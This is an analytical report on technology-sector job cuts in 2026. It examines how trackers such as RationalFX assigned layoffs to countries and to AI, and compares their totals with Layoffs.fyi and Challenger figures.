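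Atlassian cut jobs to pay for more investment in AI and in sales to large businesses, and to reach steady profits sooner. In its message to staff, Atlassian (2026) denied that it was simply replacing people with AI but said it would be "disingenuous" to pretend that AI had no effect on how many people it needed in some areas. More than 900 of the jobs cut were in software research and development, according to The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO*. TechRepublic reported that Atlassian expected to finish the restructuring by the end of its fiscal year in June.

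**Telstra.** RationalFX's figure of 650 combines two proposals the company put to staff in the same week. One would cut 442 roles at Telstra itself, and the other up to 209 at a data and AI joint venture with the consultancy Accenture. *Telstra mass offshoring puts jobs and capability at risk*, a statement by the communications workers' union (CWU), describes the 209 as Australian roles, and Telstra's own cuts seem to have been in Australia too. Of the three Australian entries, this is the only one where the country label fits. However, Accenture owns 60% of the joint venture and has its headquarters in Dublin, so applying the headquarters rule strictly might have assigned those 209 jobs to Ireland.

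The 442 is also a net figure. Telstra told its business-services division that it proposed to make 631 roles redundant by 30 June, according to Information Age's *Telstra to axe 800 more jobs, move some roles to India*. It also proposed 254 new roles under the Indian technology company Infosys, which would stay in Australia, and 10 at Telstra. That leaves a net loss of 367, which matches the union's figure for the division and its service teams. The other 75 came from elsewhere in Telstra. Before subtracting new jobs, the two proposals covered at least 840 roles.

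Chief executive Vicki Brady told staff the aim was to reduce complexity and operate more efficiently, according to HRD's *Telstra flags hundreds of job cuts in fresh restructure*. Telstra said it wasn't proposing to replace any of the roles with AI, although RationalFX links all the Australian cuts to AI. The joint venture planned to move some of its work to a team in India.

Counting by these locations lowers Australia's total from 4,450 to between 1,500 and 2,000, depending on WiseTech and on whether all the jobs Envato cut were in Australia. A full count would also include the jobs that American companies cut in Australia.

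**ams OSRAM** has its headquarters in Premstätten, Austria, and a second base in Munich. On 10 February it announced a savings programme that would affect around 2,000 employees, roughly half of them in Europe (ams OSRAM, 2026). The other half work in Asia, according to Eurofound's *Osram, Internal restructuring in World* (2026).

ams-OSRAM's chief executive and finance chief told shareholders in June that the European cuts would fall mainly in Germany (Kamper and Irle, 2026, *Hauptversammlung der ams-OSRAM AG*). They listed Regensburg, Schwabmünchen and Herbrechtingen among the affected sites, along with Malaysia. Standardised products would move to Asia, where they said production could cost up to 50% less, so Malaysia would gain some jobs as well as lose some. They also expected the Premstätten site to grow over the next few years, despite the transfer of about 70 employees to Infineon,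 another chipmaker, which was buying part of the business.

Counting the cuts by workplace would therefore leave Austria with few or none of its 2,000, and would raise Germany's total from 200 to perhaps 1,000 or more. The 2,000 also include the closure of the factory in Schwabmünchen, which the company had already announced in October 2025. The factory employed 270 people. Sixty of them had received offers of jobs in Regensburg, according to Eurofound's *Osram, Closure in Germany* (2025).

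The headquarters rule works better for Sweden and the Netherlands, where the main employers, Ericsson and ASML, were cutting mostly at home. Ericsson (2026) notified the Swedish Public Employment Service on 15 January that it might cut about 1,600 positions in Sweden to lower its costs. Eurofound expects those jobs to end between 31 December 2026 and 30 June 2027, so almost all the jobs in Sweden's figure still existed at the end of the first quarter. RationalFX doesn't explain the other 300 in its total of 1,900. They may be cuts in other countries, because Ericsson said it was still looking for savings across the group and wouldn't announce them separately.

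ASML announced on 28 January, the same day as its annual results, that it planned to cut 1,700 jobs. In its message to staff, ASML (2026) said it was well placed to benefit from strong growth in the chip industry. It wanted fewer managers because employees, suppliers and customers had complained that the company was becoming slow and complicated. Eurofound (2026) puts 1,500 of the jobs in the Netherlands, mostly at the headquarters in Veldhoven, and Bloomberg's *ASML Plans to Cut 1,700 Jobs to Reduce Management Layers* (2026) reported that the rest were in the United States.

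ASML described its cut of around 1,700 jobs as a possible "net reduction", according to Business Recorder's *Dutch tech firm ASML says to cut around 1,700 jobs* (2026). More people than that could lose their current roles if the company also creates new ones. RationalFX lists ASML's figure alongside gross figures such as Amazon's 16,000.

ASML and Atlassian together cut up to about 840 jobs in the United States, all of which RationalFX counts as foreign. Cuts at WiseTech's American subsidiary would add to that number. The assumption that about a tenth of the foreign companies' cuts were American jobs therefore looks reasonable.

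### Singapore and India

Livspace, an online service that designs and fits out home interiors, accounts for most of Singapore's total of 1,196. TradingPlatforms, which has the same total for Singapore as RationalFX, lists 1,000 cuts at Livspace in the text carried by Oman Observer. Crypto.com cut about 180 jobs, which leaves about 16 for the third company.

Neither firm says where Livspace's staff worked. Livspace is based in Singapore, but it started in Bengaluru and India is its main market, so most of the 1,000 jobs it cut were probably in India. If all of them were, Singapore would have at most 196 cuts. Even that may be too high, because Crypto.com's cuts were spread across its worldwide workforce.

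India's figure of 1,620, by contrast, is too low because it omits 1,000 layoffs at Livspace and 250 at Atlassian. Adding them would raise it to 2,870, more than RationalFX lists for any country except the United States and Australia. Adding a cautious estimate of Oracle's layoffs there would put India well ahead of every other country outside the United States.

### American companies' cuts in Ireland

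Ireland isn't on RationalFX's list, although many American technology companies have their European headquarters there. Besides the 300 Irish roles at risk at Amazon, RTÉ reported another 150 at Oracle. With the 50 or so at eBay, the total is about 500, which would place Ireland between Spain and France. Block had about 300 employees in Ireland and had opened new offices in Dublin weeks before announcing its layoffs. If it cut the same share of staff there as elsewhere, about 120 more people lost their jobs.

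These numbers are upper limits for the companies concerned. A role is "at risk" when an employer has proposed cutting it and is consulting the staff, some of whom may keep their jobs or move to other roles.

RationalFX also ranked cities in February, and attributed more than 16,500 cuts to Seattle. According to Dayanand, this was largely because companies such as Amazon have their headquarters there. An Amazon employee dismissed in Dublin would count towards Seattle's total. Amazon's official notice listed just over 1,400 jobs in the city.

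The Irish figures also suggest that companies don't always spread their cuts evenly across countries. In its much larger round in May, Meta told about 350 of its 1,800 Irish employees that they might lose their jobs. That was 19%, about twice the worldwide rate.

The Central Statistics Office estimated that Ireland's information and communication sector had 20,300 fewer workers in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a drop of 10.7%. Computer programming and consultancy accounted for 16,200 of that. The sector's total fall is about 40 times the number of Irish jobs that Amazon, Oracle and eBay put at risk during the quarter.

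The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the official one is a net change over a year, based on a household survey. Dermot O'Leary, chief economist at the stockbroker Goodbody, suggested that companies might be reversing the pandemic hiring boom, and noted that employment in the sector was still a third higher than before it. But a country missing from RationalFX's list still had a fall of this size, so a blank or a small number on that list is a poor guide to a national job market.

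### Do the low figures for China and Japan mean few layoffs?

RationalFX lists 150 job cuts in China and 70 in Japan, which have two of the world's largest technology industries. In February it had found no confirmed layoffs in either country or in Indonesia, but it cautioned that differences in what companies disclose might affect the totals, Dayanand reported.

The firm probably missed some layoffs in other countries because of the sources it used. TechCrunch publishes in English, Layoffs.fyi and TrueUp draw largely on English-language news, and WARN notices cover only jobs in the United States. The five largest foreign employers on the list all publish their announcements in English. Layoffs that a Chinese company announced only to its own staff or a local newspaper would be much harder for these trackers to find.

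The small numbers elsewhere in the list support this explanation. RationalFX recorded five cuts in the United Arab Emirates, so it doesn't exclude small layoffs. It recorded 1,539 cuts at seven companies in Israel, ten times its figure for China, although Israel has only about 10 million people. Israel has an unusually large technology industry for its size, but its companies also sell mainly abroad, often raise money in the United States and get regular coverage in English. It is hard to believe that they cut ten times as many jobs as Chinese companies did.

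RationalFX counts job cuts under the country where a company has its headquarters, which probably lowers the Asian figures too. It counts the jobs Atlassian cut in Japan as Australian. It also counts ams OSRAM's 2,000 cuts as Austrian, though about half are in Asia, where the company has factories in China and in Malaysia, a country that isn't on RationalFX's list.

There is a better case that Japan's low figure is partly real. Large Japanese companies often cut staff through voluntary retirement and transfers instead of dismissals, and a list of layoffs may reasonably exclude those. Japan would then have had few layoffs in the narrow sense, but it could still have lost many jobs.

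This evidence doesn't give a better number for either country, but it makes weak coverage a more likely explanation for the low counts than a lack of layoffs. This is especially true for China, where 150 cuts in a quarter would be fewer than the crypto exchange Gemini alone made.

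## How much of each share was put down to AI?

RationalFX linked 37,638 of the quarter's 78,557 job cuts, or 47.9%, to AI. Oracle made two-thirds of the AI-linked cuts. The share falls to 23% if Oracle is left out of both totals, and rises to 68% if Oracle is kept in and Amazon's cuts are also counted as AI-linked.

RationalFX counted cuts it could attribute "directly or indirectly" to AI or automation, according to the release printed by IT Edge News. Readers of the news coverage may not have known the test was this loose. Tom's Hardware made a much stronger claim, reporting that the 37,638 cuts came from "the reduced need for human workers".

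### Which companies make up the total?

RationalFX's release names a few AI-linked companies but gives no full list. TradingPlatforms, whose count is nearly identical, published a full list in April, which Oman Observer carried. The table leaves out Snap, the owner of Snapchat, because the company announced its 1,000 cuts after the quarter ended.

| Company | Headquarters | AI-linked cuts | Share of 37,638 |
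|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | United States | 25,254 | 67.1% |
| Block | United States | 4,000 | 10.6% |
| WiseTech Global | Australia | 2,000 | 5.3% |
| Atlassian | Australia | 1,600 | 4.3% |
| Livspace | Singapore | 1,000 | 2.7% |
| Meta | United States | 900 | 2.4% |
| eBay | United States | 800 | 2.1% |
| Pinterest | United States | 675 | 1.8% |
| Telstra | Australia | 650 | 1.7% |
| All nine | | 36,879 | 98.0% |

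RationalFX also linked 200 cuts at Envato to AI. Its March list, reported by TechNode Global, adds 350 at ANGI Homeservices, an American site for finding tradespeople, and 119 at MercadoLibre, a Latin American online marketplace. That leaves 90 for all other companies combined. The remainder rises to 290 if RationalFX put Meta's figure at 700, which is likely given that it counted 200 fewer cuts there than TradingPlatforms did.

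Either way, the remainder is too small to include both Crypto.com, which cut about 180 jobs, and Gemini, which cut about 200, though both companies gave AI as a reason. The list does include eBay, which said only that it was matching its structure to its "strategic priorities". RationalFX justified including it by saying that the company had been introducing AI tools for product listings, pricing and customer service. RationalFX doesn't seem to have applied a consistent rule.

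By early March, RationalFX had linked 9,238 of 45,363 cuts, or 20%, to AI. Its list then included 254 cuts at Oracle. RationalFX later raised Oracle's figure to 25,254 and counted all 25,000 added cuts as AI-linked, which accounts for 88% of the rise in AI-linked cuts from 9,238 to 37,638.

### AI-linked cuts by country and sector

Neither firm has published a usable breakdown by country of the quarter's AI-linked cuts. In April, TradingPlatforms reported 65,357 "AI-related" layoffs in the United States, but its worldwide total for AI-linked layoffs was only about 39,000. It had evidently used the figure for all American layoffs.

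The next table instead adds up the companies named above, each under its headquarters country.

| Headquarters country | AI-linked cuts | All cuts | AI-linked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 32,000 | 59,510 | 54% |
| United States without Oracle | about 6,700 | 34,256 | 20% |
| Australia | 4,450 | 4,450 | 100% |
| Singapore | at least 1,000 | 1,196 | at least 84% |
| All other countries | at most about 400 | 13,401 | at most 3% |

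No European company is among those named, although ams OSRAM, Ericsson and ASML together cut 5,600 jobs. In July, TradingPlatforms listed 1,367 AI-related job cuts in Europe but still named none of the three, according to Oman Observer's *Global tech workforce shrinks by over 156,000 jobs* (2026).

The AI-linked share of cuts differs sharply between the two largest sectors. In cloud and SaaS, AI-linked cuts at Oracle and Atlassian alone make up about 95% of the sector's total. In e-commerce, eBay's 800 AI-linked cuts make up only 4%, because Amazon's cuts aren't counted as AI-linked. If they were, the e-commerce share would be about 90%.

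### What happens if Oracle or Amazon is treated differently?

The AI-linked total can't include Amazon's 16,000 cuts, because only 12,384 remain after subtracting Oracle's. The table shows how much the treatment of these two companies affects the results.

| How the cuts are counted | AI-linked | All cuts | AI-linked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 37,638 | 78,557 | 47.9% |
| Amazon counted as AI-linked | 53,638 | 78,557 | 68.3% |
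| Oracle's cuts put at 12,000 | 24,384 | 65,303 | 37.3% |
| Oracle and Amazon left out | 12,384 | 37,303 | 33.2% |
| Oracle left out | 12,384 | 53,303 | 23.2% |
| Oracle kept, but not as AI-linked | 12,384 | 78,557 | 15.8% |

RationalFX's statements about Amazon conflict. In March its analyst Alan Cohen said that Block and Amazon had "explicitly tied workforce reductions to AI", but the list in the same release left Amazon out. The firm had put Amazon's 14,000 October cuts at the top of its AI-linked list for 2025, according to African Eye Report's *2025’s AI-related Tech Job Cuts Neared 70,000* (2026). Amazon described its January cuts as the completion of the October reorganisation, so RationalFX put the first round of that reorganisation down to AI but not the second.

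The case for linking even the October round to AI is weak. Amazon called AI a transformative technology in its memo to staff while arguing for fewer layers, but days later chief executive Andy Jassy said the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least" and put them down to culture. By the company's own account, neither round should be counted as AI-linked.

By July, TradingPlatforms had changed its treatment of Amazon and counted all 17,094 of the company's cuts that year as AI-linked. It reported that AI accounted for 56.2% of tech layoffs in 2026 and called it their "dominant driver". If it had not counted Amazon's cuts as AI-linked, the share would have been 45.5%, slightly lower than in April.

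It also revised how many of Meta's cuts it linked to AI. In April it linked 900 of roughly 2,400, apparently leaving out the 1,500 from January. It still left out 1,500 when it linked 8,900 of 10,400 cuts to AI, in figures reported by Compare the Cloud's *Nearly 77,000 tech job cuts in 2026 traced directly to AI restructuring* (2026). In July it counted all 10,400.

### Three meanings of "due to AI"

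A company can cut jobs because of AI in at least three senses. Software may already be doing the work. Managers may expect that it soon will, or that a smaller team with AI tools will be enough. Or the company may need the money for data centres and AI products, in which case it could be dismissing people whose work no software can do.

RationalFX called Oracle's cuts "entirely AI-driven" and described them as a shift of resources into automation and AI infrastructure. TradingPlatforms said Oracle was cutting costs to pay for data centres and that AI was not replacing its workers on a large scale, but later in the same text it said automation was replacing "a wide range of administrative, support, and technical functions".

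Oracle's own explanation was closer to saying that AI was replacing workers. In its quarterly results of 10 March, three weeks before the layoffs, Oracle (2026) said AI had become so efficient at writing code that the company was reorganising its product-development teams into smaller groups, and that this let it build more software "in less time with fewer people". Co-chief executive Mike Sicilia made the same point to investors, according to Gizmodo's *Oracle will downsize its product teams because of AI*.

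Oracle said in its annual report for the year to May 2026 that adopting AI across its operations had "resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". The sentence comes in a passage about the risks of restructuring, after a list of other reasons for adjusting the workforce, including management changes, product changes, performance issues, new strategies and acquisitions. Oracle doesn't say how many jobs were lost for any of these reasons.

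The explanation about code also covers only part of the company. Of the 539 people on Oracle's Kansas City list, 127 (24%) were software developers or product managers. Oracle may also have used AI to do some of the others' work, but it hasn't said so.

The idea that Oracle cut jobs to pay for data centres comes mainly from TD Cowen, the bank that forecast the layoffs, and from the trackers. It is plausible because Oracle expected to spend $50 billion on capital projects that year and planned to raise up to $50 billion from investors. But the company said customers were paying up front for most of the equipment needed for its newest large AI contracts, or supplying the chips themselves. TD Cowen's highest estimate of the savings, $10 billion, would also have covered only a fifth of the year's capital spending. TechRepublic's *Oracle Cuts 21,000 Jobs as It Rebuilds Around AI* reports that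 Oracle later told the BBC it would "continually balance our resources" as its cloud and AI businesses grew, which is vague enough to fit either explanation.

**Block** and **WiseTech** mostly fit the second sense. Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, argued that a much smaller team with AI tools could do more, which is a judgement about how the company would run after the cuts. TradingPlatforms went further, calling AI "an immediate replacement for certain roles" at Block. WiseTech said AI had already changed how engineers work, but its cuts run until mid-2027, so many must depend on gains it hadn't yet made.

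**Amazon** fits none of the three based on its January email, which cited layers and bureaucracy. TradingPlatforms justified its later change by citing Jassy's warning that generative AI would shrink the corporate workforce. That warning describes what Amazon expects and doesn't establish why it cut 16,000 jobs in January. Amazon also planned to spend up to $200 billion on capital projects in 2026, so saving money for AI is a possible motive, though the company didn't give it as a reason.

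Layoffs at some of the smaller companies were attributed to AI in the third sense. Atlassian cut jobs partly to raise money to invest in AI. Pinterest told investors that its layoffs would let it prioritise AI-focused teams and products. It also reduced office space and reorganised its sales staff.

A rough estimate for the first two senses together is 12,000 to 14,000 jobs, or 15% to 17% of the worldwide total. Product development made up 24% of the Kansas City list, and research and development employed 30% of Oracle's remaining staff. If 24% to 30% of Oracle's cuts were in those teams, and AI coding tools explain all of those cuts, that is about 6,000 to 7,700 jobs. Block and WiseTech account for the rest. The Kansas City office, formerly Cerner's, may not be typical, so the estimate only indicates scale. It does suggest that most of the 37,638 cuts are AI-linked only if cuts made to pay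 for AI are counted.

### Was every Australian cut AI-linked?

RationalFX said that "every single one" of Australia's 4,450 layoffs was tied to AI and automation, and that Australia was the only country in its data where this was true. The claim holds for WiseTech and, more loosely, for Atlassian, which acknowledged that AI played some part. Together, the two companies made 3,600 of the cuts, or 81%.

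The attribution to AI doesn't hold for Telstra's 650 cuts. RationalFX said the company had "explicitly framed" them as part of a shift to AI-assisted work, but Telstra had denied that it was proposing to replace any of the roles with AI. Some of the jobs were at its data and AI joint venture, which may be why the cuts were linked to AI. RationalFX's release offers no evidence for attributing Envato's 200 cuts to AI.

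The claim is even weaker as a description of Australian jobs. Only about 1,500 to 2,000 of the 4,450 jobs were in Australia, and Telstra accounts for about 33% to 43% of those.

### Scapegoat or undercount?

Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at the outsourcing company Cognizant, told Nikkei Asia he didn't know whether the quarter's cuts were related to actual productivity gains. He said AI sometimes "becomes the scapegoat" when a company has hired too many people or wants to shrink. He expected companies to see real gains in another six months to a year. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had earlier told a summit in India that some companies were "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, according to Tom's Hardware. He said AI was also displacing some workers.

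Hodjat had said that Cognizant, his employer, didn't expect to lay off staff. But on 29 April the company announced an AI overhaul called Project Leap, according to Outlook Business' *Cognizant Plans 4,000 Job Cuts as AI Slows IT Demand* (2026), and TradingPlatforms later put its cuts at 15,000. He predicted Cognizant's plans poorly, but that doesn't refute his point about the first quarter.

The two firms that compiled the numbers led with the AI totals but shared some of his doubts. RationalFX wrote that companies' AI explanations were "becoming harder to take entirely at face value", and predicted that many would quietly rehire, often abroad and at lower pay. In July, TradingPlatforms analyst Stanislava Savisheva called AI "the default explanation" for layoffs and said many of the year's cuts were strategic decisions rather than a direct result of AI replacing workers.

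Others think the AI share is too low. TechRadar, drawing on Nikkei Asia's story, noted that many companies cite only cost-cutting, so a tracker that depends on their statements would miss cuts in which AI played a part. Amazon is the most important possible case, because its 16,000 cuts exceed the total of all AI-linked cuts outside Oracle. RationalFX also seems to have missed some companies that did name AI, such as Gemini and Crypto.com.

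These arguments are mostly about different things. Hodjat's argument is strong against the claim that software had taken over the work of 37,638 people, for which neither tracker provides evidence. The undercounting argument is more convincing if "AI-linked" includes cuts that free money for AI, since a company can make those cuts without mentioning AI.

Wider employment data suggest that AI has had a modest effect. The University of Sydney's *Tech companies are blaming massive layoffs on AI* (2026) cites research by the AI company Anthropic, which found that 22- to 25-year-olds entering occupations exposed to AI had become around 14% less likely to find a job in a given month since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The article calls such signals meaningful but concentrated, and short of the sweeping displacement that companies imply. If AI mainly leads companies to hire fewer beginners, layoff trackers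 won't count that effect.

In October, Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data firm Lightcast, said of the idea that AI was replacing workers in large numbers, "we are not seeing that in the labor data" (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026).

### What reasons did American employers give?

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) sorts announced American job cuts by the reason employers give. AI was the leading reason in March, with 15,341 of 60,620 cuts, or 25%. Over the whole quarter it came fifth, with 27,645 of 217,362, or 13%. Market and economic conditions came first, with 45,103.

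These shares are lower than RationalFX's partly because Challenger covers every industry. It doesn't publish the reasons for technology cuts separately. If every AI-linked cut had been in technology, they would have made up 53% of the sector's 52,050 cuts, so the real share must be lower if any other industry cited AI. Challenger also noted that Oracle hadn't released a total, so Challenger's count probably left out most or all of Oracle's layoffs.

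AI's 25% share for March may depend on Dell almost as heavily as RationalFX's 47.9% depends on Oracle. Challenger said that month's technology cuts came primarily from Dell's annual filing, which showed headcount falling by about 11,000. Only two of the reasons Challenger listed for March, AI and closings (13,931), had totals large enough to include 11,000 cuts. Dell hadn't described its reduction as a closure, so unless Challenger split the number between several reasons, it probably counted Dell's cuts under AI. Without those 11,000, AI's share would be 9% for March and 8% for the quarter.

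A few large announcements can sharply change the share of job cuts attributed to AI in Challenger's monthly reports. The share reached 40% in May, when employers cited AI for 38,579 of 97,006 cuts (CME Group, 2026). It was about 3% in October. In November it rose to 28%, and Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said consumer-goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). For the first eleven months of 2026 the share was 21%, or 142,393 cuts (CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026).

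## How did the quarter compare with those before and after it?

Technology companies announced more job cuts in the first quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2025. They probably also announced more than in early 2024, but that comparison depends heavily on Oracle. Cuts stayed high through May and then slowed, so the year's total will almost certainly be far below the 318,592 that RationalFX projected.

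### First quarters since 2023

Layoffs.fyi, which covers technology companies worldwide, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which covers US-based employers, both have first-quarter figures going back to 2023.

| First quarter | Layoffs.fyi | Challenger (technology only) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 167,674 | 102,391 |
| 2024 | 57,269 | 42,442 |
| 2025 | 29,845 | 37,097 |
| 2026 | 71,447 | 52,050 |

The last Layoffs.fyi figure comes from Salesforce Ben. TechRadar, the source for the earlier years, gave 70,474 for 2026, presumably because it checked the tracker before a few more companies were added. The Challenger figures come from three Challenger, Gray & Christmas reports: *Job Cuts Jump in March 2024 to Highest Total Since January 2023* (2024), *Federal Cuts Dominate March 2025 Total* (2025) and *Challenger Report March 2026* (2026).

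In both the Layoffs.fyi and Challenger counts, 2026 had the worst first quarter since 2023, with roughly half as many cuts as in the first quarter of 2023. Cuts were higher than in the first quarter of 2024, by 25% in the Layoffs.fyi count and 23% in Challenger's.

Layoffs.fyi recorded a 139% rise in first-quarter layoffs from 2025 to 2026, while Challenger recorded a 40% rise. The Layoffs.fyi increase is larger largely because 2025 was a low starting point in its data. Its first-quarter total had fallen 48% between 2024 and 2025, while Challenger's had fallen only 13%.

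In early 2025 Challenger counted more cuts at American employers than Layoffs.fyi counted worldwide, so the two must be measuring different things. CME Group points out that Challenger's total can include vacant posts that an employer has decided not to fill. It can also include some people who take early retirement. A tracker based on news of layoffs would miss many of these.

### Why RationalFX's total needs its own history

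The 163% difference between Layoffs.fyi's 29,845 for early 2025 and RationalFX's 78,557 for early 2026 is not a reliable measure of how much layoffs rose, because RationalFX usually finds many more cuts than Layoffs.fyi does. The gap between their counts also varies too much for a simple correction.

| Period | RationalFX | Layoffs.fyi | RationalFX divided by Layoffs.fyi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 430,000 | 264,320 | 1.6 |
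| 2025 | about 244,000 | 124,201 | 2.0 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 78,557 | 71,447 | 1.1 |

RationalFX's 2023 figure comes from its end-of-quarter release in IT Edge News (2026), and its 2025 figure comes from Slashdot's *Global Tech-Sector Layoffs Surpass 244,000 In 2025*. The release doesn't give a total for any earlier first quarter. If RationalFX had counted twice as many cuts as Layoffs.fyi in early 2025, as it did for the whole year, its total would have been about 60,000, and the rise to 78,557 would be about 32% instead of 163%.

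The ratio for 2026 is low partly because RationalFX closed its count at the end of March, and trackers keep adding layoffs to a quarter after it ends. TrueUp, for example, had listed over 135,700 cuts for the year by mid-May, including about 18,600 in April and nearly 16,000 in May, according to CFO Brew's *Tech layoffs are officially getting hard to count* (2026). That leaves about 101,000 for the first quarter, 29% more than RationalFX had published. Some of the gap comes from Oracle, where TrueUp listed 30,000 cuts.

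RationalFX's own figures for different years aren't fully comparable either. Its largest entry for 2025 was Intel, which confirms that the "Nvidia" in its February release was a slip. According to Slashdot's summary, Intel's headcount fell from 109,000 to around 75,000 during the year, a drop of about 34,000 that matches the 33,900 layoffs RationalFX listed. The firm therefore seems to have counted Intel's net headcount change as layoffs in 2025, but it didn't count Dell's in 2026.

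### How much depends on Oracle?

Business Today reported that Layoffs.fyi had counted 40,482 layoffs by the evening of 31 March. Layoffs.fyi then appears to have added 30,000 layoffs at Oracle. The table replaces the Oracle entry with other figures.

| Oracle's layoffs | Layoffs.fyi total for the quarter | Compared with early 2025 | Compared with early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40,482 | +36% | −29% |
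| 12,000 | 52,482 | +76% | −8% |
| 16,787 | 57,269 | +92% | 0% |
| 20,000 | 60,482 | +103% | +6% |
| 25,000 | 65,482 | +119% | +14% |
| 30,000 | 70,482 | +136% | +23% |

The increase since 2025 doesn't depend on Oracle. Layoffs were higher than in early 2024 only if Oracle laid off more than about 16,800 people, or about 15,800 if the 973 layoffs that Layoffs.fyi added next belong in the quarter. Oracle's staff numbers make a figure near 20,000 more plausible than 30,000, and that would reduce the increase since early 2024 on this count from 25% to about 6%.

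The first row compares the rest of the industry unfairly, because it removes the largest employer from 2026 but keeps the largest in 2024 and 2025. Oracle did lay off thousands of people, and they belong in the total. The table only shows how much the result depends on an unconfirmed number.

By early May, Layoffs.fyi had raised its first-quarter figure to around 81,700. Adding Dell's reported 11,000 could explain the increase, which is about the same size. It would also help explain the tracker's total for the year, which NerdWallet put at more than 92,000 after Meta's April announcement. With the higher first-quarter figure, 2026 would exceed 2024 even if Oracle had laid off only 5,600 people. But Dell's staff also shrank by 13,000 in the year covered by its March 2024 report. If Layoffs.fyi left that out of its 2024 total, adding it would raise the number of Oracle layoffs needed from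 5,600 to about 18,600.

Challenger's figures provide a separate check because they probably leave out most or all of Oracle's cuts. Its first-quarter total was higher than in early 2024, but that increase also depends on one company, Dell. Without Dell's cuts, the total would be 3% below the early 2024 figure.

This gap is much easier to close, though. Adding 1,400 Oracle layoffs would bring the total without Dell up to the 2024 level, and Oracle's official notices alone cover 1,750 jobs. Challenger may also have counted Dell in early 2024, which would make the 2026 quarter look even worse by comparison. It can hardly have counted all 13,000 Dell cuts, since that would leave only 1,224 for all other technology companies combined in March 2024. This comparison is the best evidence that American technology employers cut more jobs in early 2026 than two years before.

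### Were the cuts more concentrated than before?

In each of the three counts for the first quarter of 2026, two employers made more than half of the cuts, although the pair was not the same in every count.

| Count | Period | Two largest employers | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs.fyi | First quarter of 2026 | Oracle, Amazon | 64% |
| RationalFX | First quarter of 2026 | Oracle, Amazon | 53% |
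| Challenger | First quarter of 2026 | Amazon, Dell | 52% |
| RationalFX | All of 2025 | Intel, Amazon | 22% |

The Layoffs.fyi row is based on the assumption that the total of 71,447 includes entries of 30,000 for Oracle and 16,000 for Amazon. Challenger doesn't publish a ranking of employers. If it counted Amazon's 16,000 cuts, it must have put them under technology, because in January it recorded 22,291 cuts in that sector but only 3,193 in retail and 2,339 in warehousing.

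The last row covers a whole year, and the share of the two largest employers naturally falls as a count covers a longer period and more companies. A fair comparison would need the same ranking for the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, but the published totals for those quarters don't include one.

Average layoffs per company suggest indirectly that the cuts were less concentrated in early 2024 than in the first quarter of 2026. Layoffs.fyi counted 152,922 layoffs at 551 companies in 2024, according to NerdWallet, or about 280 per company. In the first quarter of 2026 the average was nearly 900. For two employers to have made 64% of the cuts in early 2024, they would have had to lay off about 36,900 people between them, which seems unlikely in a year of many small rounds.

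Early 2025 is less clear, because 64% of that quarter's much lower total is only about 19,200 people. But the whole quarter had fewer layoffs than Layoffs.fyi lists for Oracle alone in 2026, so even a medium-sized round made a difference. Salesforce's layoff of just over 1,000 people in February 2025 was more than 3% of the quarter's total.

Companies were already making larger rounds of cuts before Oracle did. IBTimes UK's *Laid Off in 2026* (2026) gives Layoffs.fyi's average as 441 people laid off per employer in 2025, and 476 in 2026 up to 6 August. Oracle and Amazon made the average for early 2026 exceptionally high. Without them it falls to about 330, not far above the 2024 level.

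### April and May

On Challenger's count, the first quarter wasn't the worst part of the year.

| Period in 2026 | Technology cuts | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 52,050 | 17,350 |
| April | 33,361 | 33,361 |
| May | 38,242 | 38,242 |
| June to November | 54,797 | 9,133 |

The April figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas's *Challenger Report* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported the figure for May, the highest for any month since August 2024. TrueUp's count peaks in March instead, at almost 50,000 cuts, because it includes Oracle's cuts in that month.

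Meta made the largest single announcement of April. It said it would cut about 8,000 jobs on 20 May, and it froze 6,000 vacancies, according to the TradingPlatforms release in African Eye Report. The cuts raised Meta's total for the year to 10,400 and moved it from fourth place to third, ahead of Block. The 8,000 made up most of the 12,921 cuts TradingPlatforms had added to its worldwide total since early April.

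The April cut shrank Meta much more than the 2,200 cuts RationalFX listed for the first quarter. HR Dive (2026) reported from the company's earnings call that Meta ended March with more than 77,900 employees, only 1% fewer than in December. Finance chief Susan Li said hiring in advertising and infrastructure had partly offset the job losses.

### Did the United States, cloud and e-commerce stay in front?

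American companies made a larger share of the cuts as the year went on. They made 69.7% of the cuts RationalFX counted in 2025 and 75.8% of those in the first quarter of 2026. By 26 June, TradingPlatforms had counted 121,072 cuts at American companies, according to HR Dive (2026). Its projection of 306,193 cuts worldwide for the year implies about 148,500 by then, so the American share had reached about 82%. These shares cover all cuts by companies based in the United States, including jobs in other countries.

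The order of the other countries changed more. Australia was still second, but its total had risen only from 4,450 to 4,491. Israel's total had risen to 3,286 and India's to 2,577, putting both ahead of Austria, Sweden and the Netherlands, whose totals had each come almost entirely from one company.

TradingPlatforms published new sector figures in August, when its worldwide total was 163,427 (IT Edge News).

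| Sector | Cuts by 7 April | Share | Cuts by early August | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and SaaS | 28,390 | 35.4% | 37,492 | 22.9% |
| E-commerce and marketplaces | 18,769 | 23.4% | 22,633 | 13.8% |
| IT services | at most 1,520 | – | 16,756 | 10.3% |
| Social media | 2,897 | 3.6% | 13,592 | 8.3% |
| Enterprise software | at most 1,520 | – | 13,308 | 8.1% |

Cloud and e-commerce still led, but their combined share had dropped from 59% to 37%, and much of their lead dated from the first quarter. TradingPlatforms still listed Oracle at 25,254 layoffs, according to IANS's *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (2026), and in July it listed Amazon at 17,094. Without these two companies, IT services would rank first, followed by social media, enterprise software, cloud and, well behind, e-commerce with about 5,500.

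In the new leading sectors, too, most of the layoffs came from a single company. Cognizant's 15,000 cuts probably account for about 90% of layoffs in IT services, and Meta's probably account for more than three-quarters of those in social media.

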